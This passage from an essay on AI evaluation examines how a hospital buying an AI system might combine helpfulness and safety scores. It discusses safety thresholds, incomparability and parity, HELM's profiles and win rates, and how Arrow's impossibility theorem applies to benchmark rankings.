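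Measurement error is a more serious difficulty. B declined 75 of a hundred dangerous requests, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 83 per cent, and it may not meet a bar of 0.7. A cautious tester can require the bottom of that range to meet the bar. This takes a lot of testing for grave failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand dangerous requests, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble what real attackers will try.

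A fixed bar also has a practical advantage over a more finely graded rule. When a launch date is close, someone in the company can always argue that the model's new abilities justify a small lapse. If the company set the bar beforehand, the safety staff have a simple answer.

### When no risk is zero

Strict priority faces a worse objection than the threshold does. Two systems almost never have exactly the same risk, so helpfulness almost never affects which one ranks higher. A system that scores 0.951 for safety beats one that scores 0.950, even if the safer one is nearly useless. A system that refuses every request would rank highest of all.

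One reply is to treat small differences in safety as ties, but this can send the hospital round in a circle. Suppose it ignores any difference of less than 0.05, and it is looking at three new systems:

| System | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.98 | 0.60 |

X and Y tie on safety, and X is more helpful, so X beats Y. Y beats Z in the same way. But Z beats X because it is 0.08 safer, so the hospital has no best choice. It could avoid this cycle by sorting safety scores into fixed grades, such as 0.90 to 0.95, but the edges of the grades would then be thresholds.

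A better reply is to give up strict priority and keep the threshold. Under a threshold, a system that refuses everything passes on safety and then comes last on helpfulness. The hospital accepts some risk, as it does whenever it prescribes a drug, but no more than a stated amount in return for convenience. Avoiding AI systems wouldn't bring the risk to zero, because a nurse who can't ask the system about a dose may guess.

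The stated amount should depend on how many people use the system. At a safety score of 0.95, a hospital that gets a hundred dangerous requests a year would get about five dangerous answers, and a thousand such hospitals would get about 5,000. The buyer for one hospital could reasonably accept a system that the developer should not release, because the developer is responsible for all of the hospitals.

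## The case for a separate score for each purpose

A hospital and a developer can reasonably set different standards for the same system, and both can use the same test results if the tester publishes a profile with one score for each criterion. An overall score is less useful to them. Systems A, B and C all scored 0.75 with equal weights, and someone who sees only that figure can't tell whether a system declined 60% or 95% of dangerous requests. Anyone who has the profile can still calculate a total using their own weights.

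This is a good reason to publish the separate scores, but the tester could still publish a total beside them. Pluralists about function go further and argue that no total could be right for everybody.

### The argument from pluralism

1. A standard of performance comes from a function.
2. Functions are relative to a use, or to the question somebody is asking.
3. No use or question is privileged.
4. So no overall score holds for all of them.

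Vaesen's example of the shaver shows that not every standard comes from a function. This does little to weaken the case for separate scores, because the other things people care about also vary between users. A crime novelist and a primary school can use the same assistant to write stories but disagree about how much blood it should describe.

The claim that functions are relative to uses is also too strong. On Preston's theory, the proper function of a plate depends on its history, not on who is asking. But the pluralist's argument only requires that an artefact have several functions, and a general-purpose assistant gets a new task from every user.

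The argument also needs an unlisted premise, that the different standards favour different systems. If they didn't, one ranking could serve every use. There is some evidence that standards diverge for language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy with their calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday scenes continue, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

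The hardest claim to defend is that no use is privileged. Oldenburg and colleagues support it with the example of desert ants, which find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This method works well where there are no landmarks and would work very badly in a forest, but neither place is the correct one for testing navigation. Some uses of an AI system do deserve much less weight than others. A tester has no reason to reward a system for helping poisoners, and a provider's written statement of purpose is a reason to favour some uses over the rest. Many legitimate uses remain after these exclusions, and it is hard to see why a novelist's should count for more than an accountant's.

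Even if all of this is true, people who weight the purposes differently can still agree on which system is best. A system that dominates all the others comes first under any positive weights, though novelists and accountants may give it different scores.

### A decision can supply the weights

The main reply to the pluralist is that nobody buys a system for all uses at once. The hospital wants an assistant to draft letters and answer staff questions about drugs. Once it has specified these uses, it can decide how bad a dangerous answer would be compared with an unhelpful one, and set its weights accordingly.

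Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives the philosophical basis for this reply. One thing is better than another only with respect to a "covering consideration", such as beauty or well-being, much as Geach thought that a thing can be good only as a thing of some kind. Chang applies this even to comparisons between human life and the pleasure of a good meal. An emergency doctor could save lives for 20 hours a day, but she works for 16 and spends some of the remaining time eating well. She hasn't misjudged the value of life, because what matters in deciding how to live includes more than the number of lives she saves.

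The reply refutes the claim that overall scores are always meaningless, but it is less decisive about who should set the weights, because people in a hospital have different interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. A system can perform almost perfectly and still serve one group at the expense of another. The finance office may want faster letters, while patients may care mostly about wrong doses. Naming the decision doesn't settle that disagreement, so the hospital also needs a fair way to choose the weights. It still has to buy a system, and it can at least defend its weights to the people they affect.

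The remaining argument applies to testers who publish results for strangers. The right weights depend on the decision, and these testers don't know what decision each reader is making. A hospital can have good reasons for choosing weights that suit its own work, but a public leaderboard would need weights that suited hospitals, novelists and programmers alike. Liang and colleagues don't believe that any way of combining scores could satisfy all preferences or fit all circumstances. They still think single numbers are useful, and compare them to calorie counts. The comparison seems apt, since a calorie count helps somebody trying to lose weight but not somebody with a nut allergy.

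### No common unit and no ranking

A bolder defender of profiles might say that even the hospital can't weigh helpfulness against safety, because the two have no common unit. This runs together two ideas that Chang separates. Two values are incommensurable if no unit measures both of them. Two options are incomparable, with respect to some consideration, if they can't be ranked at all, even as equals. (Usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they aren't equally good.)

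The Pythagoreans discovered the original case of incommensurability in geometry. No unit of length, however small, goes a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, even though anyone can see that the diagonal is longer.

Mathematicians later put both lengths on one scale, the real numbers, so an example without any scale may be more convincing. Suppose one assistant writes slightly clumsy letters and another writes elegant ones but regularly recommends fatal doses. The hospital can rank them without knowing how many elegant letters are worth one death. Chang adds that people can sometimes rank values by importance, or measure a difference with an imprecise unit that gives only a range. Aristotle denied that money could measure all values, but even he hinted that an agreed currency might be good enough for practical purposes.

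A hospital's weights can be stipulations of this kind. Without a common unit, the hospital can't find the correct weights by measurement, but some choices of weights may still be better than others, and the hospital may still be able to rank the systems.

### When a small improvement settles nothing

There is a better argument that some options resist ranking. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined somebody choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly better legal career wouldn't settle the matter. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the hospital, with A+ as a version of system A whose helpfulness has risen from 0.90 to 0.91, it runs as follows:

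1. A is neither better nor worse than C for the hospital.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than C.
4. So A and C are not equally good either.

If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C. A single weighted sum can't represent the judgements of a purchasing committee that accepts the premises. It gives A and C the same total at exactly one weight, and at that weight even the slightest improvement to A raises its total above C's.

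Some philosophers conclude that options like these are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be compared, but that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A row of sculptors could start with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before, and end with somebody plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks one small step in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the row, including Michelangelo. Her *Hard Choices* (2017) argues that choices are typically hard because the options are on a par, rather than because we are ignorant or lack a common unit.

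Other philosophers think that these cases are only vague. Broome's *Incommensurateness is vagueness* compares them to cases where neither of two colours seems redder, although they don't seem equally red. Nobody concludes from such cases that there is a fourth relation of redness. Broome offers two arguments for treating "better" in the same way and says that neither is conclusive. An earlier argument of his relied on a principle to which critics have found many counterexamples, but Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, defends a similar view without it. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, also objects to the row of sculptors. If "comparable" is a vague word, like "heap", we can't trust an argument that moves one small step at a time, since the same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument by itself is consistent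 with vagueness, but argues on other grounds that parity is different from vagueness.

On the vagueness view, the hospital's priorities might support a weight on helpfulness somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55, with no figure in that range more correct than another. A beats C at weights above 0.5 and loses below that, so "A is better than C" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Replacing A with A+ lowers the crossing point only to about 0.49, which is still inside the range. A would need a helpfulness score of about 0.98 to beat C at every weight in the range. The vagueness view can therefore explain, without adding a fourth relation, why the small improvement doesn't settle the comparison.

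People who believe in parity can use the same range. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On that view, each weight in the range represents a preference the hospital may rationally have. The committee can therefore use a range without deciding which philosophers are right.

The committee should first check whether it can't decide because it lacks information. If it doesn't know how many dangerous requests its staff send, it can find out, and the range may shrink. More testing won't help if the range stays wide once the committee has the facts.

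### Choosing with a profile

The hospital can start by removing every system that another one dominates. None of A, B and C is dominated, so all three stay. If B's developer releases an improved version, B2, that scores 0.80 for both helpfulness and safety, B2 dominates B, and the hospital can drop B without choosing any weights. A tester can then report, for each remaining system, the weights that give it the highest total.

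| System | Helpfulness | Safety | Comes first if the weight on helpfulness is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | above 0.67 |
| B2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | between 0.375 and 0.67 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.95 | below 0.375 |

The committee that couldn't decide between A and C, with weights from 0.45 to 0.55, can now easily choose B2, which scores highest at every weight in that range. Committee members can often agree on a system in this way while still disagreeing about the exact weight.

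Removing dominated systems is safe only if the profile includes everything that matters to the buyer. B may be cheaper than B2, for example. Liang and colleagues give the example of GPT-J, a small model that did rather badly in their tests but suits many users because they can easily adapt it with their own data. The differences also have to be real, and if the tester used a hundred requests of each kind, B2's lead of five requests on each criterion could easily be luck.

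Dominance becomes rarer as a profile gets longer. If two systems are equally likely to be ahead on each criterion, and the criteria are independent, the chance that one dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two criteria and 1 in 64 with seven. Real scores often rise and fall together, which makes dominance more common than these figures suggest. Even so, Liang and colleagues say that when a set of tests is broad enough, each of two models is almost always better on at least one of them.

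Dominance requires the winner to be *at least as good* on every criterion. If systems can be on a par on a single criterion, this requirement shouldn't be weakened to "not worse". Hedden shows that the weaker wording makes "better" cyclic in principles about what is better for several people. The same can happen with criteria. Suppose that skill at letters and skill at translation are on a par as kinds of helpfulness, that protecting records and giving careful drug advice are on a par as kinds of safety, and that small improvements don't change this.

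| System | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| P | Letters, slightly improved | Records |
| Q | Letters | Drug advice, slightly improved |
| R | Translation, slightly improved | Drug advice |
| S | Translation | Records, slightly improved |

P writes better letters than Q and is not worse on safety, so P would beat Q. By the same rule, Q would beat R, R would beat S, and S would beat P. If the rule required "at least as good" instead of "not worse", no system here would dominate another.

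Sometimes two systems remain, and each wins over part of the hospital's range. Some theories of choice say that the hospital then can't justify buying either, since neither system is at least as good as the other. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that an option not be worse than any alternative, so the hospital may buy either. The *Incommensurable Values* entry describes a risk of allowing this. The hospital might replace C with a slightly worse version of the A it turned down, and later replace that with a slightly worse version of C. Each switch looks permissible, but the original C dominates the system the hospital ends up with. The hospital can avoid this by comparing each new candidate with every system it has owned or rejected, as well as its current one.

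A profile should also include a line stating what use each score is valid for. A helpfulness score of 0.90 might come from a test of drafting letters in English. The hospital could then learn very little from it about how well the system summarises scans or answers a patient in Polish. Changing the score's weight wouldn't help, because the test measured the wrong task.

### HELM

The best-known attempt to publish a profile is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Liang and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2022. They first listed the uses and qualities they would ideally test, so that readers could see what was missing. They chose 16 core scenarios, each of which combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions about news in English. For each scenario they tried to measure seven qualities: accuracy, calibration, robustness to changes such as typing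 errors, fairness across dialects and groups, bias, toxicity (offensive or abusive output), and efficiency. This gives 112 possible scores for a model, of which they could measure 98.

HELM also tested 30 models under the same conditions. Previously, models had been tested on only 17.9 per cent of its core scenarios on average, and some well-known models had no test in common. HELM raised the average to 96 per cent.

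The separate scores show differences that an average would hide. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, with 72.6 per cent. Its score fell to 38.9 per cent when the testers altered the text to check robustness. That drop would matter to a hospital whose staff type in a hurry. Meta's OPT was the best model at predicting the text of tweets, but did much worse on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White English.

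Liang and colleagues presented these results as a table of scenarios and qualities, and left for later the question of how to combine them into one number. They advise readers to choose the scenarios and qualities that match their own use. In 2022 the hospital would have found no good match, because HELM had no clinical or biomedical data, a gap the paper acknowledges.

HELM does combine some scores. It ranked models by their mean win rate across its 16 core scenarios, as *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes. A model's win rate is the chance that it beats another model chosen at random on a given measure. Among the hospital's original three systems, A has a win rate of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, C has the reverse, and B has 0.5 for each, so all three have a mean win rate of 0.5. The method ignores the size of a lead, and it can rank models differently from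 an average of the scores.

Later versions of HELM also report both separate and combined results. *VHELM* (2024) tests models that handle images as well as text, and ranks them by mean win rate, both within each aspect and overall. HELM is now a family of leaderboards, including MedHELM, which fills the gap in clinical tasks. HELM Capabilities, which Stanford launched in 2025, ranks models by their average score across five scenarios instead of by mean win rate, but readers can still look up each scenario separately.

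### Readers who combine the scores anyway

A critic can say this history was predictable, because readers want to know which system is best and will combine the scores themselves, probably less carefully than the tester would. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that so many results could overload people. Developers also merge criteria that a buyer might want to see separately. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026), who wants evaluations to report distributions rather than single verdicts, points to a chart Anthropic published in 2022 that gave one accuracy score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together.

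The objection is strongest against a bare table, because readers may count how many rows each system wins. This weights each criterion by the number of scores the tester split it into. If a profile has five scores for helpfulness and one for safety, safety gets a sixth of the weight, although nobody decided that it should. HELM's original design makes this mistake easy. It measures robustness and fairness partly by checking how accurate a model remains when the testers change the text. Liang and colleagues found that both correlate strongly with accuracy, so a reader who counts rows counts something close to accuracy three times.

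Publishing only a total would stop readers from combining the scores badly, but it would impose the tester's weights even on readers they don't suit. A popular index with bad weights misleads many buyers in the same direction, while a hospital that combines scores badly makes only one bad purchase. The index also gives developers a reason to train for whatever it weights most heavily.

As well as publishing a table of scores, a tester can group scores that measure nearly the same thing, suggest weights for a few uses, such as a hospital or a law office, and give the range of weights over which each system ranks first. Someone in a hurry can then take the total for the use closest to their own. If a nurse on the purchasing committee thinks the weight on safety is too low, she can look up how far it would have to rise before a different system came first.

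## Whether rankings by different criteria can be combined

A reader who distrusts any choice of weights can instead compare systems two at a time and prefer whichever is ahead on more criteria. This ignores the size of each lead, so she doesn't have to decide how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth. But the results can be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every other method based only on rankings has some fault too.

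### A majority that goes in a circle

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a contradictory vote in HELM's results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For formal logic, three older models came out in these orders, with their scores in brackets:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
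| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length of answer in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, accuracy and brevity. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model therefore loses to another on two of the three criteria. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785: majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even when every voter's ranking is consistent.

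This cycle looks less serious when the scores are included. GPT-3.5 wins on length by 0.17 bytes, a fraction of one character, and GPT-4 wins on accuracy by 25 percentage points, but each lead counts as one vote. Most buyers who saw the scores would readily choose GPT-4, so the puzzle arises largely because the rankings omit the size of each lead.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if any three models formed a cycle on any three of six measures. With about 20 models, that allows over 20,000 combinations per subject. Cycles are therefore easy to find, but a typical comparison may not contain one.

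### Arrow's conditions

Arrow published his theorem in 1950, about voters choosing between social policies. To apply it here, we put criteria in place of the voters and AI systems in place of the policies. A rule takes each criterion's ranking of the systems and produces one overall ranking. If there are at least two criteria and three systems, no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
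- **Social ordering.** The overall ranking covers every pair of systems and is consistent. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every criterion puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each criterion ranks those two, whatever other systems are on the list.
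- **Non-dictatorship.** No single criterion settles every comparison on which it has a preference, regardless of the others.

The hospital's two criteria show why these conditions conflict. System A scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.60 for safety, B2 scores 0.80 on both, and B scores 0.75 on both. Suppose also that the ranking doesn't depend on the systems' names, an assumption that Arrow's proof doesn't need. Then, when one system is more helpful and the other is safer, the rule must always rank the more helpful one higher, always rank the safer one higher, or always declare a tie.

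The rule can't use ties to settle disagreements between the criteria. A would tie with both B and B2, so B and B2 would have to be equally good, but B2 is better than B on both criteria. The rule therefore has to follow the same criterion whenever the two disagree, which makes that criterion a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Giving the criteria unequal votes doesn't help, because if safety has two votes and helpfulness has one, the safety ranking decides every disagreement. With a weighted sum that gives safety two thirds of the weight, a large lead in helpfulness can still outweigh a small deficit in safety.

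The hospital could add price as a third criterion and give each criterion one vote. No criterion would then be a dictator, but the cheaper system would win whenever helpfulness and safety disagreed, which the committee probably didn't intend.

### When a weak model changes the order

Averaging each system's ranks instead of voting on each pair of systems avoids cycles. HELM's mean win rate gives the same order as average rank. Neither method satisfies independence, however, so adding a system can reverse the order of two already on the list.

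Gordienko and colleagues show this with MMLU's questions on world history. They took the 15 most accurate models and averaged their ranks for accuracy, time and length. Claude-3-Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude-3-Opus dropped one place on time and GPT-3.5 did not. Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth overall, behind both of the others, although its own scores had not changed. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15.

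Some engineers think this is acceptable. In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) defend the Borda count, which awards points by rank, for choosing between designs. They accept that losing independence is devastating in theory but doubt that it is as bad in practice. Their doubt is reasonable if the buyer only wants the system in first place and the reversal is further down. The loss matters more in a ranking that developers advertise, because a company could enter a weak, fast model just to push a rival down.

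Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, had already applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks, treating tasks as voters. In one example, two models tie on win rate over nine tasks. Then a third model is added that loses to the first on all nine tasks and to the second on only six. This puts the first model ahead of the second, even though no buyer would choose the third model over the first.

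They also tested eleven real benchmarks that rank models by win rate. For each, they took the best fifth of the models and searched the rest for the additions that would change the order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model moved by half the length of the ranking or more.

Zhang and Hardt used another test for seven benchmarks that average numerical scores. They calculated what would happen if random answers replaced part of a task's answer key. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but shouldn't change their order. The overall ranking often changed a lot, especially on benchmarks where the best models differed from task to task. They concluded that benchmark designers have to trade diversity of tasks against stability of the ranking.

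The result for averages is less surprising than it sounds, because randomising part of a task's answer key has the same effect on an average as giving the task less weight. Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of changes that would disrupt the ranking most, and these changes could randomise 99 per cent or more of a task's key. Roughly, then, they found that a ranking depends on the weights when the tasks rank the systems differently, as in the hospital's choice between A and C.

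### Rankings that fit together

The universal domain condition requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues reply to the earlier work that real criteria may never produce the sets that cause problems. They describe three patterns in rankings that guarantee a consistent majority. Single-peakedness is the best known.

We can arrange the models in a row and, for each criterion, plot a line that is higher for models that rank higher on that criterion. The rankings are single-peaked if some order of the models gives every line only one peak, so that no line falls and then rises again.

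MMLU's questions on human ageing give an example. With GPT-4-1106-Preview on the left, GPT-4-0613 in the middle and GPT-3.5 on the right, the models' ranking falls from left to right on accuracy, rises on time, and peaks in the middle on length. A different model ranks first on each criterion, but GPT-4-0613 beats each of the other two models on two of the three criteria.

No such row exists for the formal logic results. Each of the three models comes last on one criterion, so whichever model is in the middle, one criterion ranks it below the models on both sides.

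In the second pattern, called group-separable, any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that every criterion ranks all of one group above all of the other, though criteria may disagree about which group is on top. In the third, called distance-restricted to degree 1, any two criteria disagree about the order of at most one pair of models. If the rankings follow one of these patterns, a majority vote meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain, though for the first two patterns the number of criteria must also be odd.

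Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 settings, each combining a set of models with a set of measures. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings, or 41 per cent. They were group-separable on every subject in 1,208 settings and distance-restricted in 461.

These totals mix easy cases with hard ones. Four of the six measures were slightly different ways of marking an answer correct, so they naturally agreed. Of the 415 settings that used only those four, 411 were single-peaked on every subject. Of the 3,071 settings that included time or length, 1,015 were, or 33 per cent.

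A majority can be consistent even when none of the patterns holds. With accuracy, time and length as the criteria, the majority gave a consistent ranking in 3,825 of 4,731 cases. In 3,965 cases, one model beat every other, which is enough for someone buying a single system. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing from it by whatever matters most for the application.

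All of these tests on MMLU compared accuracy with efficiency. The study's closest criterion to safety is robustness. On 63 datasets, the researchers compared six older classification programs by accuracy and by how well they handled two kinds of corrupted data. The rankings were single-peaked on only seven datasets, though the majority was consistent on 51. One of Zhang and Hardt's eleven benchmarks checks image generators for nudity, but it ranks them only on that. Neither study compared helpfulness with the refusal of dangerous requests, and the results for accuracy and speed are a poor guide to how often rankings by those two criteria could be combined.

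The hospital's rankings of A, B2 and B are already single-peaked, with B2 in the middle of the row. But the problem with ties remains, because the hospital has an even number of criteria, two.

### Whether the theorem applies to scores

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, but testers usually have scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls a method of combining results ordinal if it uses only which model beats which on each dataset, and cardinal otherwise. A weighted sum is cardinal, and it meets versions of all five conditions. It ranks every pair consistently, respects agreement between the criteria, and compares A with C using only their scores. If both weights are positive, neither criterion always decides the ranking.

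Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility still holds when each criterion has its own numerical scale, if we can't compare a point on one scale with a point on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes voting methods for benchmarks, describes comparability as a demanding requirement and raises the question of whether a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. If the hospital can say how many unhelpful answers are as bad as one dangerous answer, it has made its scores comparable, and the theorem doesn't rule out its formula.

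Numerical scores can also be nothing more than rankings. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, imagine a team choosing between three designs. The team first grades each design from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent) on four criteria of equal weight. It then scores the designs again by rank, giving three points to the best design on each criterion, two to the next and one to the worst. The table shows the grades, with the points for rank in brackets.

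| Criterion | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4 (2) | 5 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Safety | 5 (3) | 1 (1) | 3 (2) |
| Controllability | 4 (2) | 5 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Revenue | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 4 (3) |
| Total | **14** (8) | 13 (**9**) | 11 (7) |

Design 1 wins by grades, but Design 2 wins by ranks, even though the team considered Design 2's safety inadequate. Design 1 trails by one point on each of three criteria under both methods, but its lead on safety shrinks from four points under grades to two under ranks.

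*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of six small Norwegian language models under two reasonable-looking procedures, which differed in how they rescaled scores, averaged them and posed the questions. The two procedures ranked the models in largely opposite orders, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. Several choices changed at once, so rescaling may not be the main cause. But even when a tester publishes an average to three decimal places, the ranking may depend on choices that few readers will notice.

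### The dispute among engineers

Engineers have argued since the 1990s about whether Arrow's theorem affects the choice of a design. As Jacobs and colleagues recount, George Hazelrigg claimed in 1996 that the theorem matters greatly. He argued that some popular design methods are logically inconsistent because they try to satisfy customers as a group, when there is no such thing as group satisfaction.

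Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson replied in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem applies only indirectly to design. They said that an engineer combines criteria, even when many people are involved. Engineers can usually measure each criterion on an external scale, and for nearly every requirement, less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. They concluded that preferences in engineering are commonly single-peaked.

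That inference is too quick, as Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, shows with four alternatives, *a* to *d*, in order of increasing power:

| Criterion | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Weight | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| Power to weight | *c*, *b*, *d*, *a* |
| Cost | *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* |

Each criterion is sensible on its own scale, but no single way of ordering the four options gives each of the three rankings a single peak. A majority of the criteria puts *a* above *b*, *b* above *d*, and *d* above *a*, so majority rule produces a cycle. The same could happen with AI systems, even though more helpfulness and more safety are both always better.

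In 2005 Maarten Franssen argued, in reply to Scott and Antonsson, that combining criteria has the same structure as combining votes, and that Arrow's conditions are reasonable for criteria if we interpret them properly. He did note that criteria, unlike voters, normally don't count equally. Gaertner thinks we can allow for this by counting an important criterion more than once. With only two criteria, that makes the important one a dictator in Arrow's sense.

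Jacobs and colleagues think the two sides were partly talking about different things. Hazelrigg was combining the preferences of people, while Scott and Antonsson were combining the performance of designs on several criteria. The hospital has to do both, since the committee members disagree and the criteria favour different systems. Better safety tests could give the hospital comparable scores on the criteria, but it would still need a way to compare a nurse's preferences with those of the finance office.

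Scott and Antonsson seem right about combining criteria whenever the engineer has comparable scores, and Franssen seems right whenever she has only rankings. Which of them is right about a given benchmark depends on whether its numbers are comparable across criteria or only rank the systems.

### The same dispute about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument. Thomas Kuhn said that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but can still reach different conclusions because they interpret or weigh these criteria differently. Gaertner describes how Samir Okasha treated the five criteria as voters in 2011, with each one ranking the theories. Arrow's theorem then seemed to rule out every acceptable method for choosing a theory, although Kuhn had thought there were many.

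Okasha adopted Sen's solution, which is to use more information than rankings contain. Okasha's main example is Bayesian inference, which uses two probabilities for each theory. One is the theory's probability before the evidence came in, and the other is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Scientists can multiply the two to compare theories, and these probabilities carry far more information than two rankings would.

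OpenAI's reward for safe completions also multiplies two numbers, helpfulness and safety, but with less justification. Multiplying the two numbers in Okasha's example follows from probability theory, whereas no similar theory supports multiplying helpfulness by safety instead of adding them.

Jacob Stegenga objected to Okasha that in most cases of interest to scientists, we can only rank theories on a virtue such as simplicity, and can't compare one virtue with another. Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich have proposed a middle course, in which every theory is graded on every criterion using the same set of verdicts. A hospital assessing an AI system could try this by agreeing on what "unacceptable" means for helpfulness and for safety, so that the grade is equally bad for both. The grades would be cruder than scores out of a hundred, but the hospital might find them easier to defend.

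### Safety as the dictator

Someone who has only two criteria, and only rankings on each, can keep Arrow's other four conditions by letting one criterion be a dictator. Strict priority for safety, for example, gives a consistent order for any set of rankings, ranks one system above another when both criteria do, and compares two systems without reference to a third.

"Dictator" is a loaded word for a criterion, because a political dictator wrongs the people whose wishes he ignores, whereas choosing a complicated theory does not wrong simplicity, which has no wishes. Marcel Weber accordingly proposed dropping the non-dictatorship condition in science and letting fruitfulness determine the ranking of theories. Okasha considered giving accuracy the same role and decided against it. Scott and Antonsson also rejected the idea for engineering, writing that dictatorship by one criterion "is not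 a rational solution".

However, the criteria reflect people's interests. If the hospital ignores helpfulness, it overlooks patients who would have received better care from a more helpful system. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the safety failures are, which we can't determine from Arrow's theorem.

A minimum safety score prevents either criterion from deciding every comparison, and it doesn't require an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness. This works provided that the hospital ranks all systems that pass above all those that fail, and ranks the systems within each group by helpfulness. If the minimum is 0.7, safety decides between A and B because only B passes, and helpfulness decides between B and C because both pass. The resulting order is consistent, it follows the two criteria whenever they agree, and adding a new system doesn't change the order of the existing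 ones.

Scott and Antonsson pointed out that engineering designs often face limits, such as the stress at which a part breaks or a regulation the product must meet. Gaertner doubts that such limits make the rankings single-peaked, but the limits can still help by removing options before anyone compares the rest.

The hospital needs more than a ranking to apply its safety bar, because it has to know how safe each system is. One system will rank first for safety even if all of them give dangerous answers to about half of the dangerous requests.

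## Whether capability and safety scores measure different things

The hospital has assumed that its safety score measures something its helpfulness score doesn't. But suppose the safety test were a written exam on prescribing rules. A system with more medical knowledge would do better on the exam and also handle more of the ordinary requests. If the committee weighted the two scores equally, it would believe that half of the total reflected safe behaviour, when nearly all of it reflected medical knowledge. If systems with higher helpfulness scores tended to have lower safety scores, however, the hospital would face a real trade-off, at least among the systems on sale.

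Scores can also rise together without counting anything twice. For a cook who serves both mutton and pork, a knife's scores for carving each meat might do this. The hospital counts knowledge twice only if its safety test measures knowledge *in place of* safe behaviour. A high correlation is a reason to check the test's questions, but it doesn't by itself show that knowledge is counted twice.

### Validity belongs to a use

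A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what people take its score to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can check directly. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its core requirements are that tests of the same thing should largely agree (convergent validity) and that they should agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). For example, two tests of whether models help criminals should rank the models similarly, and neither should rank them exactly as a chemistry exam does.

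*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4 per cent of them presented any evidence of construct validity. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, and "harmlessness" is one of the contested terms.

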